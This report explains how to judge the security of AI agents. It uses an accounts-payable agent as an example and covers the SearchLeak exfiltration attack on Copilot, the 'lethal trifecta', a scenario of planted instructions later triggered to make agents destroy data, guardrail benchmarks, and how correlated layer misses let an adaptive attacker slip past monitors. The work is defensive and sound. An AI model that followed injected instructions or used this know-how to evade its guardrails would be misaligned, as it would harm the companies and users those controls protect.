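A similar attack on Copilot, SearchLeak, came to light in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, it combined three weaknesses, none of which was enough on its own. The victim had to click once on a genuine Microsoft link. One guardrail neutralised the harmful part of Copilot's answer, but only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already sent the request. The data left through another Microsoft domain, which was on the list of approved sites that Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too,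 and says there is no evidence of malicious use. But the repairs after EchoLeak seem to have closed one route out and left the assumption about approved sites in place.

### Permitted parts and harmful combinations

EchoLeak needed flaws in several layers, but some attacks need none. In a compound threat, the agent is allowed to take each action, but the combination causes harm. One example is the customer list posted on Slack, which Microsoft's toolkit would have allowed.

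Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the best-known combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

The accounts-payable agent has all three, because it knows suppliers' prices, reads emails from strangers and can send emails. Each of these is reasonable for its permission broker to approve separately. The danger grows as users add tools from different makers, since no single maker is responsible for the combination. Even one tool can combine all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

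Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. He advises users who combine tools to avoid the trifecta entirely. That advice is sound, but the accounts-payable company can't follow it completely, because its agent has to read and answer suppliers' emails. The company could let the agent email only the supplier addresses it has on file. That would stop a stranger from receiving the prices, but not a dishonest supplier (T7).

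The trifecta also covers only data theft. Path B causes a loss without any private data leaving the company, because the dangerous combination there is text from outsiders and authority to pay. The split claim (T15) is another compound threat, since each of its six payments is within the agent's limit. A layer could catch it only by adding up the payments to each supplier over several days, and none of the company's layers does this.

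Matsuoka offers a way to find controls that stop a combination. The paper considers a scenario in which many agents carry a hidden instruction, something later activates it, and the agents destroy data on a large scale. Six conditions must all hold:

1. The instruction is present.
2. It survives until the attacker needs it.
3. Something triggers it.
4. The agent has the authority to act.
5. A valuable target is within reach.
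6. Detection and recovery fail to contain the damage.

The attack must also reach many agents. The instruction can come in a software release they share, or someone can plant it later, for example in shared memory. Either way, a message must then trigger it in many of them. Alternatively, the agents can pass the attack to one another.

Matsuoka then looks for minimal cut sets, which are groups of conditions whose removal blocks every route, but only if the defender removes all of them. Each of the six conditions is a minimal cut set by itself. A defender who can't reliably remove any of the six can instead block either the widespread trigger messages and the spread between agents, or the shared release, the later planting and the spread between agents. Scanning software releases addresses only the shared release, so a vendor could do it perfectly and still leave the other routes open.

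Matsuoka found no public report of the complete scenario up to 5 August 2026. The method treats each condition as either present or absent, so a filter that catches 90% of attacks doesn't count as removing that condition.

The same reasoning is useful for ordinary fraud. A false account number can reach the accounts-payable company through an invoice (path B), through the supplier portal (path C) or through an altered PDF reader (T19). In all three cases, the company loses money only if someone pays an account that nobody has confirmed with the supplier:

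> Loss = payment to an unconfirmed account AND (false invoice OR changed database OR altered PDF reader)

The company could close all three routes, but preventing payments to unconfirmed accounts is much simpler. An employee could phone each supplier, using a number already on file, before the bank accepts a new account. The bank would have to enforce the restriction, because the payment in path C bypasses the broker. This control would still fail if the criminal had changed the number on file too, or if the employee skipped the call. It also wouldn't stop the split claim, because a dishonest supplier can collect all six payments in its own confirmed account.

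## Weighing the mappings and test scores a vendor supplies

To fill in a table of attack steps, the accounts-payable company has to know what each of its layers can catch, and most of that information comes from vendors. They usually offer a mapping, which matches a product's features to entries in a threat catalogue, and a test score. Both can be accurate and still be weak evidence of how well the product would protect the company's agent.

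### Three products mapped to ATT&CK

The best evidence about mappings comes from endpoint security, the monitoring of laptops and servers for signs of attack. Endpoint security vendors have long mapped their products to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising.

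The researchers examined the detection rules of three commercial products. Each rule describes a suspicious behaviour, such as a program clearing the system's logs, and the vendor labels the rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. A technique counts as covered if at least one rule has its label.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled rules | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques covered, out of 191 | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
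| Coverage without low- and medium-risk rules | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which combines the damage an attack could do with the likelihood that an alert is correct. Analysts usually handle alerts with the highest scores first. About half of the two products' coverage came only from lower-scoring rules, whose alerts a busy team might never reach. Carbon Black scores severity but not risk, and its coverage fell only to 46% when the researchers kept just the high-severity rules.

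The percentages also don't measure how thoroughly each technique is covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which attackers run malicious code through a trusted Windows program. About one technique in ten had only one rule. One Splunk rule was labeled with six techniques.

Together, the three products covered 138 of the 191 techniques, or 72%. A Carbon Black customer who bought both of the others would add 33 techniques to the 105 already covered, and 53 would still have no rule. The gain is fairly small because the three vendors concentrate on much the same techniques.

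Even those 33 may overstate the benefit, because vendors label the same threats differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 named threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two of the products mention in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a label, and the labels matched completely for only one. Elastic and Splunk, for example, have almost identical rules for suspicious uses of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels the behaviour as communication with an attacker's machine, and Splunk labels it as data theft. Both labels are reasonable, but when two products label the same behaviour differently, a buyer who adds the second product can raise the coverage figure without being able to detect anything new.

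The researchers also examined why 53 techniques had no rule in any of the products. Twenty-one had no effective method of detection, as MITRE itself acknowledges for 14 of them. Another 13 target systems other than endpoints, and eight take place on other organisations' sites, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor could write rules for some of these and advertise a higher coverage percentage, but its customers would probably get more false alarms.

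Virkud and colleagues conclude that coverage is a poor measure of how well a product detects attacks. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that its customers often take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidelines, MITRE itself advises against treating the catalogue as a checklist.

The rules in the study date from October 2022, so the percentages are out of date. The study also included no attacks, so it can't show which of the three products detects the most.

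### What carries over to agents

Mappings for agent products have the same basic weakness, since one feature is enough to fill a category. This weakness may be worse here, because ten broad OWASP categories are much easier to fill than 191 techniques. The labels also depend on judgement. For example, the poisoned memory in T4 fits under four different headings.

A gap in a mapping can be a good sign. An email filter can't detect a criminal changing an account number on the supplier portal (path C), so a filter vendor that leaves this threat blank is being accurate. The company should be more suspicious of a vendor that claims its filter covers it.

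The endpoint study's percentages don't apply to agent security tools. The study counted rules that detect attacks, but a permission broker or sandbox prevents actions, and one well-chosen restriction can block many techniques at once. Counting techniques could make such a layer look weaker than it is. Virkud and colleagues could also read the endpoint products' rules, but a filter built on a trained model has none, so a buyer has to test it to learn what it catches.

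Jon Baker, who used to oversee MITRE's product evaluations, suggests asking when the vendor last tested each item of coverage. In Security Boulevard's *What Does MITRE ATT&CK Coverage Really Mean?* (2026), Baker warns that a system update or a changed log source can break a detection without anyone noticing, and recommends treating coverage as unknown if nobody has tested it recently. Baker now works for AttackIQ, which sells tools for such testing, but the advice is sensible. In the accounts-payable company, a new version of the PDF reader could change the text the filter receives while the mapping stayed the same.

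### How vendors have used MITRE's evaluations

MITRE also tests endpoint products by imitating known groups of attackers. MITRE says it does not rank the vendors, but vendors have still advertised their results as if they had won.

Cynet, for example, advertises that it was the only vendor in the 2024 evaluation with 100% protection, 100% detection and no false positives. The 2025 evaluation included a test made up entirely of harmless activity. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, Cynet, Cybereason and Sophos were the three vendors that blocked some of it. The 2024 result may be accurate, but a year later the advertisement alone would mislead a buyer about the product.

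A product can also score highly on detection by raising too many alerts. Forrester's earlier post *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* gives the example of searching through files and folders, which is an ATT&CK technique but also something office workers do all day. A product that raises an alert for every search will score well but annoy its users. Allie Mellen, a Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek, thinks that a vendor boasting of a 100% score has probably shown only its favourable results, used settings unrealistic for normal use, or treated the test as a competition.

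Several large vendors have left the MITRE evaluations. In September 2025, Palo Alto Networks announced that it would skip that year's evaluation. Its statement also cited its 100% technique-level detection in the previous two. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported that Microsoft and SentinelOne had also withdrawn. By Techzine's count, the number of participants fell from 29 in 2023 to 11 in 2025.

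The companies said they needed their staff for other work. That may be true, since MITRE makes the test harder every year and its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that the 2025 version might have gone too far. But a vendor that stops taking part can keep advertising its last good score, so a buyer should check the date of the test.

Palo Alto Networks has since joined a new British test called PIVOT, according to Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*. So have CrowdStrike and Sophos, which both took part in MITRE's 2025 evaluation. The testing company, SE Labs, follows each attack from start to finish and records whether a product only detected it or stopped it before it did serious harm. It expects to publish results in January 2027. The results will probably reveal little about filters for AI agents, but vendors of those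 filters could usefully copy the method.

### A vendor's test of four guardrails

Test scores for agent products usually come from the vendors. In a typical example, *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DKnownAI Guard with three competitors in April 2026, sending each product 852 harmful and 166 harmless pieces of text, 1,018 in total.

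| | DKnownAI Guard | Lakera Guard | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Azure Content Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught (recall) | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
| Harmless items allowed (true negative rate) | 150 (90.4%) | 145 (87.3%) | 149 (89.8%) | 142 (85.5%) |
| Miss rate | 3.5% | 4.7% | 12.8% | 16.1% |
| False alarm rate | 9.6% | 12.7% | 10.2% | 14.5% |

DKnownAI Guard came first on both measures. Six checks help to decide how much that means:

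1. **Who ran the test?** Beijing Caizhi Tech, the company behind DKnownAI Guard, ran it.
2. **Whose data was it?** The items came from eight public datasets, which labelled all of them as harmful. The company then reviewed the labels and decided that 166 items were harmless. Li and colleagues don't state whether the reviewers knew what each product had decided. DKnownAI Guard beat AWS on harmless items by 150 to 149, so a single disputed label could turn its lead into a tie.
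3. **Did the vendor tune the product on similar data?** Li and colleagues don't discuss this, although anyone could have trained a product on these public datasets.
4. **Which channels did the test cover?** The testers sent text directly to each product, with no agent reading emails or calling tools. The items included requests for hate speech and pornography as well as attacks on agents, and the results combine them. The accounts-payable company can't tell how many hidden instructions in invoices the product would miss.
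5. **What was the false alarm rate?** It was 9.6% for DKnownAI Guard. With only 166 harmless items, the true rate for similar text could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 15%.
6. **Which versions and settings did the testers use?** Li and colleagues give no version numbers. They counted any severity above zero as a block for Azure, but counted a block for Lakera only when it was highly confident. With a lower threshold, Lakera might have caught some of the 40 harmful items it missed, though probably with more false alarms.

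The comparison is still more informative than many because it gives the raw counts and the blocking rule for each product, as well as false alarm rates. The vendor benchmark *Gate AI* (2026) collected competitors' published scores, and the false alarm rate was the figure most often missing.

### Why false alarms can outnumber attacks

Whether a false alarm rate of 9.6% is tolerable alongside a recall of 96.5% depends on the base rate (the share of all calls that are attacks).

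Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes 10,000 calls in a month, and ten of them contain attacks. A guardrail with DKnownAI Guard's scores would catch 96.5% of the attacks, or about ten. It would also block 9.6% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 959. Only about one blocked call in a hundred would be an attack. Employees who had to review every blocked call might start approving them without looking.

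Ordinary invoices would probably cause fewer false alarms than this. Li and colleagues note that their harmless items were unusually hard to judge because they were borderline cases from collections of attacks. The next table keeps the same recall and varies the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Attacks caught, out of 10 | Harmless calls blocked | Share of blocked calls that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
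| 9.6% | About 10 | 959 | 1% |
| 1% | About 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 10 | 49% |

If ten in every 10,000 calls are attacks, then even with a 1% false alarm rate, about ten out of every eleven blocked calls would be harmless. The false alarm rate has to fall to roughly 0.1% before a blocked call is as likely as not to be an attack, and lower still if attacks are rarer.

A small test can't establish a rate that low. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tested its own guard on 110 harmless items from realistic agent runs and got no false alarms. It correctly notes that the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, or about 270 blocked calls in the accounts-payable example. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless items without a false alarm.

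### Tests by people with no product to sell

An outside tester has less reason to favour one product, but its test can still be flawed. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared ten free injection detectors. Mozilla.ai promotes its own tool for running guardrails, but it had no detector in the comparison. The attacks came from BIPIA, a public benchmark that hides instructions in emails, tables and other content.

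One detector, PIGuard, caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. None of the other detectors did consistently well on both. Sentinel, for example, caught 82% in emails but only 2% in tables. Mozilla.ai concluded that PIGuard "performed admirably".

Mozilla.ai didn't publish a false alarm rate for PIGuard, but its other figures put it at about 25%. PIGuard caught roughly 10,800 of the 11,250 attacks in emails, and 21% of all its alarms were false, which makes about 2,900 false alarms on 11,248 harmless items. The test also used ordinary prompts as the harmless items, while the attacks were inside emails and tables, so a detector could have scored well by flagging anything that looked like an email. Such a detector would be useless to a company whose agent reads emails all day.

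Liu (2026) also found, in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, that PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with attacks inserted. Mozilla.ai, however, had described BIPIA as unlike anything the detectors were built for.

Liu used two sets of simulated agent tasks to see how detectors would do inside an agent. AgentDojo includes banking, travel and office work, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without an agent and recorded the tools' outputs, which were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and marked every output that had changed.

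The table shows a selection of the fifteen detectors Liu tested. The first three columns give the share of attacks each detector caught when Liu set it to a 1% false alarm rate. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks the detector would interrupt at its default setting.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | AgentDojo tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
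| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% |

The detector that did best on BIPIA was one of the worst on AgentDojo. Results on one agent benchmark also poorly predicted results on the other, as the results for Prismor and Sheltron show. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of Horizon-Labs's training sources for text copied from the benchmarks and found none, but its developers had trained it on similar material, including tool outputs with planted instructions.

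### Why removing copied test items isn't enough

Some developers check whether their training data overlaps with the tests they report. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), for example, discloses that 21.3% of the prompts in one benchmark and 27.1% in another overlapped with the training data. A buyer should ask every vendor for figures like these and be wary of any vendor that has never checked.

A vendor could truthfully report no overlap between its training and test data and still have an inflated score. None of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's main test appeared in PIGuard's training data, but PIGuard did well because it was trained on similar attacks placed in the same kinds of emails and tables.

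Training on the attack instructions helped PIGuard little. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. Liu explains that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training data. For the accounts-payable company, a score on invoices and database records is therefore much more useful than one on typed prompts.

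Guardrails against harmful requests may have a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten of them, and the best one's score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The drop may partly reflect harder prompts, but it's large enough that a buyer should ask for results on attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

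### False alarms and settings in Liu's test

False alarm rates were more predictable than detection rates. A detector that often flagged harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. But results on ordinary writing were a poor predictor of false alarms on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence.

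Settings also made a big difference. Sheltron lets the user label where a piece of text came from. It flagged 85.6% of the harmless outputs in τ-bench when they were labeled "other", but only 4.4% when they were labeled "tool_result". A vendor could quote the lower figure in good faith while a customer who left the setting unchanged got the higher one.

Liu's detection figures are probably higher than a company would see in practice, because the attacks came from public benchmarks and nobody adapted them to a particular detector. Liu also set the 1% threshold using the same harmless text as the test, which helps the detectors. Real invoices are also messier than simulated records.

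An LLM judge can give different answers to the same question. Mozilla.ai asked a judge called FlowJudge to decide whether an agent had made a suitable tool call, and ran the test three times. The runs agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. In one example, FlowJudge gave a correct call full marks once and marked it down twice. Its developers hadn't designed it for this task, but a vendor that reports a judge's score should still say how many times it ran the test and how much the results varied.

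### How few independent tests there are

Only a handful of published tests seem to come from people with no product in the comparison. They include the ones by Mozilla.ai and Liu, the test of ten guardrails against harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight defences. Another, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), compares six guardrails for agents such as robots and finds a consistent trade-off between protection, usefulness and efficiency.

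Liu's test leaves out commercial detectors that vendors offer only as an online service, and Mozilla.ai tested only open-source models. Neither test covers gateways, permission brokers or monitors. The vendor's own figures may be the only ones available for most of the tools a company can buy.

Testing laboratories have started to design tests that no vendor commissioned. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes one with 32 scenarios for filters on inputs, outputs and retrieved documents. AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, lists the methodology with a publication date of 20 July 2026. SecureIQLab maps the scenarios to OWASP's LLM list and MITRE ATLAS, so a vendor that passes could soon advertise a mapping and a test score together. If the 32 scenarios were spread evenly over the ten OWASP categories, each category would get only about three.

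NSS Labs promises hundreds of thousands of test runs in a broader programme that includes agents' tool calls. A buyer should find out who pays for it. F5, AWS and Microsoft supported its white paper on testing guardrails, according to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026), and AWS and Microsoft sell guardrails. Their support is a reason to check whether the test includes attacks that their products handle badly, though it doesn't make the method wrong.

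The accounts-payable company can measure false alarms itself, without waiting for the laboratories. It can take the emails, invoices and database records that its agent handled last month, remove anything suspicious, and run the rest through the filter with the settings it plans to use. This requires no attacks or special skill. If the filter blocks 40 of 2,000 genuine invoices, the company can expect about 40 delayed payments a month, whatever the vendor's score.

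## Calculating what several layers miss together

Suppose the accounts-payable company has measured its input filter and its LLM judge on realistic attacks, and each misses 10%. A salesperson will probably multiply the two figures and say the pair misses only 1%. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls this multiplication the usual justification for stacking layers.

Multiplying the miss rates works only if the judge does no worse than usual on the attacks that get past the filter. If it misses half of those, the two layers together miss 5% of all attacks. The individual miss rates don't determine the joint rate, which could be anywhere from 0%, if the layers never miss the same attack, to 10%, if they always do.

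### The exact formula for two layers

If a layer scores 1 for each attack it misses and 0 for each attack it catches, its average score is its miss rate, p, and the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)). The product of two layers' scores for an attack is 1 if both layers miss it and 0 otherwise, so the average of these products over all attacks is the joint miss rate.

The correlation between the layers, ρ, is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Rearranging this gives:

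> joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula for safeguards around language models. Setting ρ to zero gives the salesperson's multiplication.

When both layers miss 10%, the square root is 0.09. A correlation of 0.45, close to the median that Yang measured between LLM judges, gives 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.09, or about 5%. For 1,000 attacks, the rounded numbers are:

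| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 10 | 50 |
| Only the filter misses | 90 | 50 |
| Only the judge misses | 90 | 50 |
| Neither misses | 810 | 850 |

Each layer misses 100 attacks in both columns, so testing the layers separately would give the same results for each column. But five times as many attacks get past both layers in the second column as in the first.

A low correlation can be misleading when the layers differ in quality. Suppose one layer misses 2% of attacks and the other misses 20%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer is then useless as a backup, but the correlation ρ is only 0.29, the highest value possible with those two miss rates.

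The formula also requires both layers to be tested on the same attacks, so a buyer can't calculate ρ from two vendors' tests on different data. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that layers in a real stack run in sequence. If the first layer rewrites the text, the second receives different input from what it was tested on.

With three layers, knowing the correlation between every pair isn't enough to calculate how many attacks all three miss. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 attacks and every pair shares ten misses, as we would expect if the layers were independent. Multiplying the three miss rates gives one attack in 1,000 that all three miss. But the ten shared misses could be the same for every pair, in which case all three layers miss ten attacks and the third adds nothing to the other two.

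### Why separately built layers miss the same attacks

Layers can fail together even if their makers have never met and share no code. Eckhardt and Lee showed why in a 1985 paper for NASA, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical software, such as flight controls, more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority result. They often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

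Eckhardt and Lee begin with the difficulty of each input, meaning the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on a given input is its difficulty squared. The joint failure rate is the average of these squares over all inputs, and the average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance:

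> joint failure rate = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the probability that the programs fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, think real inputs are probably never all equally difficult.

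Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins tossed under the same conditions. Under one set of conditions, each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another, each has a 60% chance. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

Attacks probably vary in difficulty much more than this. Suppose that each layer misses 1% of the easy attacks and 91% of the hard ones:

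| Kind of attack | Number | Missed by each layer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 100 | 91 | 83 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 83 |

Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, and the two together miss 8.3%, even though the layers are independent on any given attack. Adding more layers of the same kind helps very little. Three would together miss 7.5% and five would miss 6.2%, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates would give 0.001% for five.

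In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about two inputs in 10,000. If five versions failed independently, a majority vote among them would make failures more than 100,000 times rarer. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the vote makes them only about 100 times rarer. A security stack differs from a majority vote because a single layer can block an attack, but both fail more often than independence would predict when some inputs are harder to handle than others.

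Good layers can have this problem too, because the more attacks vary in how hard they are to catch, the less independent the layers' misses are. Two filters might each miss only 1% of attacks, but if both miss exactly those with instructions inside an image, the pair also misses 1%.

A company can do better by combining layers that tend to miss different attacks. Popov and Littlewood describe a later model, by Littlewood and Miller, in which teams use different methods. This model replaces the variance in the formula with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative.

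For example, the accounts-payable company could pair its filter with a check that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on file. Suppose the check also misses 91% of 100 attacks and 1% of the rest, but its 100 hard attacks are all among those the filter misses only 1% of the time. The pair would then miss about two attacks in 1,000, not the ten you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

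Popov and Littlewood also warn that some kinds of testing make each version more reliable but the versions less diverse. Similarly, if two vendors train their filters on the same public attacks, both filters would get better, but the attacks they still miss might overlap more.

### Counting equivalent layers

Yang expresses the overlap as the number of multiplication-equivalent layers, n. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate. The typical rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Since n independent layers would together miss gⁿ of the attacks, taking logarithms gives:

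> n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For two layers that each miss 10% and together miss 5%, n is ln(0.05) / ln(0.10), or about 1.3. The company has two layers but gets the benefit of only 1.3 independent ones. The other examples with two 10% layers compare as follows:

| How the misses overlap | Joint miss rate | n |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 10% | 1.0 |
| Same attacks are hard for both | 8.3% | 1.1 |
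| Correlation of 0.45 | 5% | 1.3 |
| Independently | 1% | 2.0 |
| Different attacks are hard for each | 0.2% | 2.7 |

The lowest possible value of n isn't always 1. A stack can't miss more than its best layer does alone, so n has a floor:

> floor = ln(lowest miss rate of any layer) / ln(g)

For layers that miss 2% and 20%, the floor is about 1.4. An n of 1.4 would mean that the weaker layer adds nothing, even though that is higher than the 1.3 of the two equal layers. To make such stacks comparable, Yang also calculates (n − floor) / (number of layers − floor), which is 0 for complete overlap and 1 for independence. The equal pair scores 0.3, and the unequal pair scores 0.

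A stack can have a high n and still miss many attacks. For example, two independent layers that each miss half of all attacks have an n of 2, but a quarter of attacks get past both. The buyer should look first at the joint miss rate, then use n to understand how much the overlap between layers contributes to it.

### The beta factor

Reliability engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in machinery, where one fault can disable both a pump and its backup. The simplest method uses the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. For two layers with the same miss rate, p, it gives:

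> joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. In the 5% example, β is about 0.47, so shared causes account for 4.7 percentage points and coincidence for the other 0.3. Adding more layers of the same kind would reduce only the 0.3, because the model assumes that a shared cause defeats every layer in the group. That assumption fits the case of a PDF reader that drops a line of text before any layer sees it well.

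As β rises, n falls. The beta factor is useful for asking what the layers have in common, but it doesn't measure how many independent layers a stack is equivalent to.

In *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the beta factor accounts only for individual failures and failures of the whole group. It therefore can't describe a fault that disables two layers out of three. Nuclear operators have mostly moved to more detailed models, but the NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data are scarce.

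The NRC's models use alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. The accounts-payable company could copy this method by recording how many layers missed each test attack. If 200 attacks get past at least one of three layers, and 20 of those get past all three, the alpha factor for all three layers is 0.1.

The handbook also advises on which components to treat as a group, and notes that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design." Likewise, two filters from different vendors are not necessarily different designs if they use the same language model. In 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant both failed because of their packing. The pumps had similar parts despite their different drives.

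### What an added layer is worth

If a stack already misses some attacks, the value of another layer is the share of those misses that it catches. Its performance on the attacks that the stack already stops makes no difference to the joint miss rate:

> new joint miss rate = old joint miss rate × (1 − share of existing misses caught)

Suppose the company's current stack misses 100 of 1,000 test attacks, and the company is choosing between two additional layers.

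| | Second text filter | Account-number check |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on its own | 50 | 400 |
| Catches, out of the stack's 100 misses | 55 | 90 |
| Attacks that still get through | 45 | 10 |

The account-number check would be a much better purchase than the text filter, even though the filter looks eight times better in a vendor's test, because the stack also misses 45 of the 50 attacks that the filter misses. To find this out, the company needs to know which attacks each layer missed, as well as how many.

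Yang found that extra rules for cloud systems reduced one rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no harmful action that any group of three LLM judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, yet for each group of judges it caught two or three that the group had missed. In these figures, an action counts as missed if a layer only referred it to a human.

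### How false alarms add up

An attack gets through only if every layer misses it, but one layer is enough to block a genuine invoice. If k layers each have a false alarm rate of f and their false alarms are independent, the stack's rate is:

> false alarm rate of the stack = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If five layers each flag 2% of harmless emails independently, together they flag 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. On 5,000 harmless emails a day, that means about 480 false alarms, compared with 100 from a single layer. The combined rate would be 2% if the layers always flagged the same emails and 10% if they never did. Overlap therefore reduces false alarms, but when layers miss the same attacks, more attacks get through.

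The problem grows when a task takes several steps. If a payment needs ten tool calls and all five layers check each one, about 64% of harmless payments would trigger at least one false alarm. This assumes false alarms on different calls are unrelated.

Layers can also interfere with each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small chat model and sent it 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. When they tested each safeguard separately, 60 prompts drew a refusal in at least one test. If the refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81. All seven safeguards together refused 83, including 23 that had been answered in every separate test. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which seems to have caused refusals that neither caused alone.

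The seven safeguards protect a chatbot, and their false alarm rates would be too high for most agents. But the experiment shows that a buyer can't rely on the formula even for harmless traffic.

### What a test with no misses can prove

A vendor may report that no attack got past its whole stack in a test. This doesn't establish a joint miss rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of catching n attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. (Here n is the number of attacks tested, not the number of equivalent layers.) Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

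> highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 / n

If a test of n cases produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in more than 30 cases. If a stack stops all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be 1%. By the same rule, showing that a false alarm rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 harmless items with no false alarms.

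A test with no joint misses is also weak evidence that two layers are independent. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, and none of 100 test attacks gets past both, their joint miss rate could still be 3%, so n could be as low as 1.5.

When some attacks do get through, a statistician can calculate an exact confidence interval, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Attacks tested | Missed by both layers | 95% interval for the joint miss rate |
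|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% |

The first two intervals overlap so much that a test of 100 attacks can't reliably distinguish an independent pair of layers from a pair with a correlation of 0.45, but a test of 1,000 attacks can.

All these limits assume that the test attacks are independent draws from the attacks the company will face. Three hundred rewordings of one hidden instruction are closer to a single test than to 300.

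### Why none of these figures limits an adaptive attacker

A miss rate is an average over a particular set of attacks, and an attacker can choose a different set. In the example of uneven difficulty, the pair misses 8.3% of attacks on average, but an attacker who learns which kind is hard and uses only that kind gets past both layers 83% of the time. Yang's measurements did not include an adaptive attacker, and the paper warns that even an n close to 2 offers no protection against someone who aims at the attacks that every layer misses.

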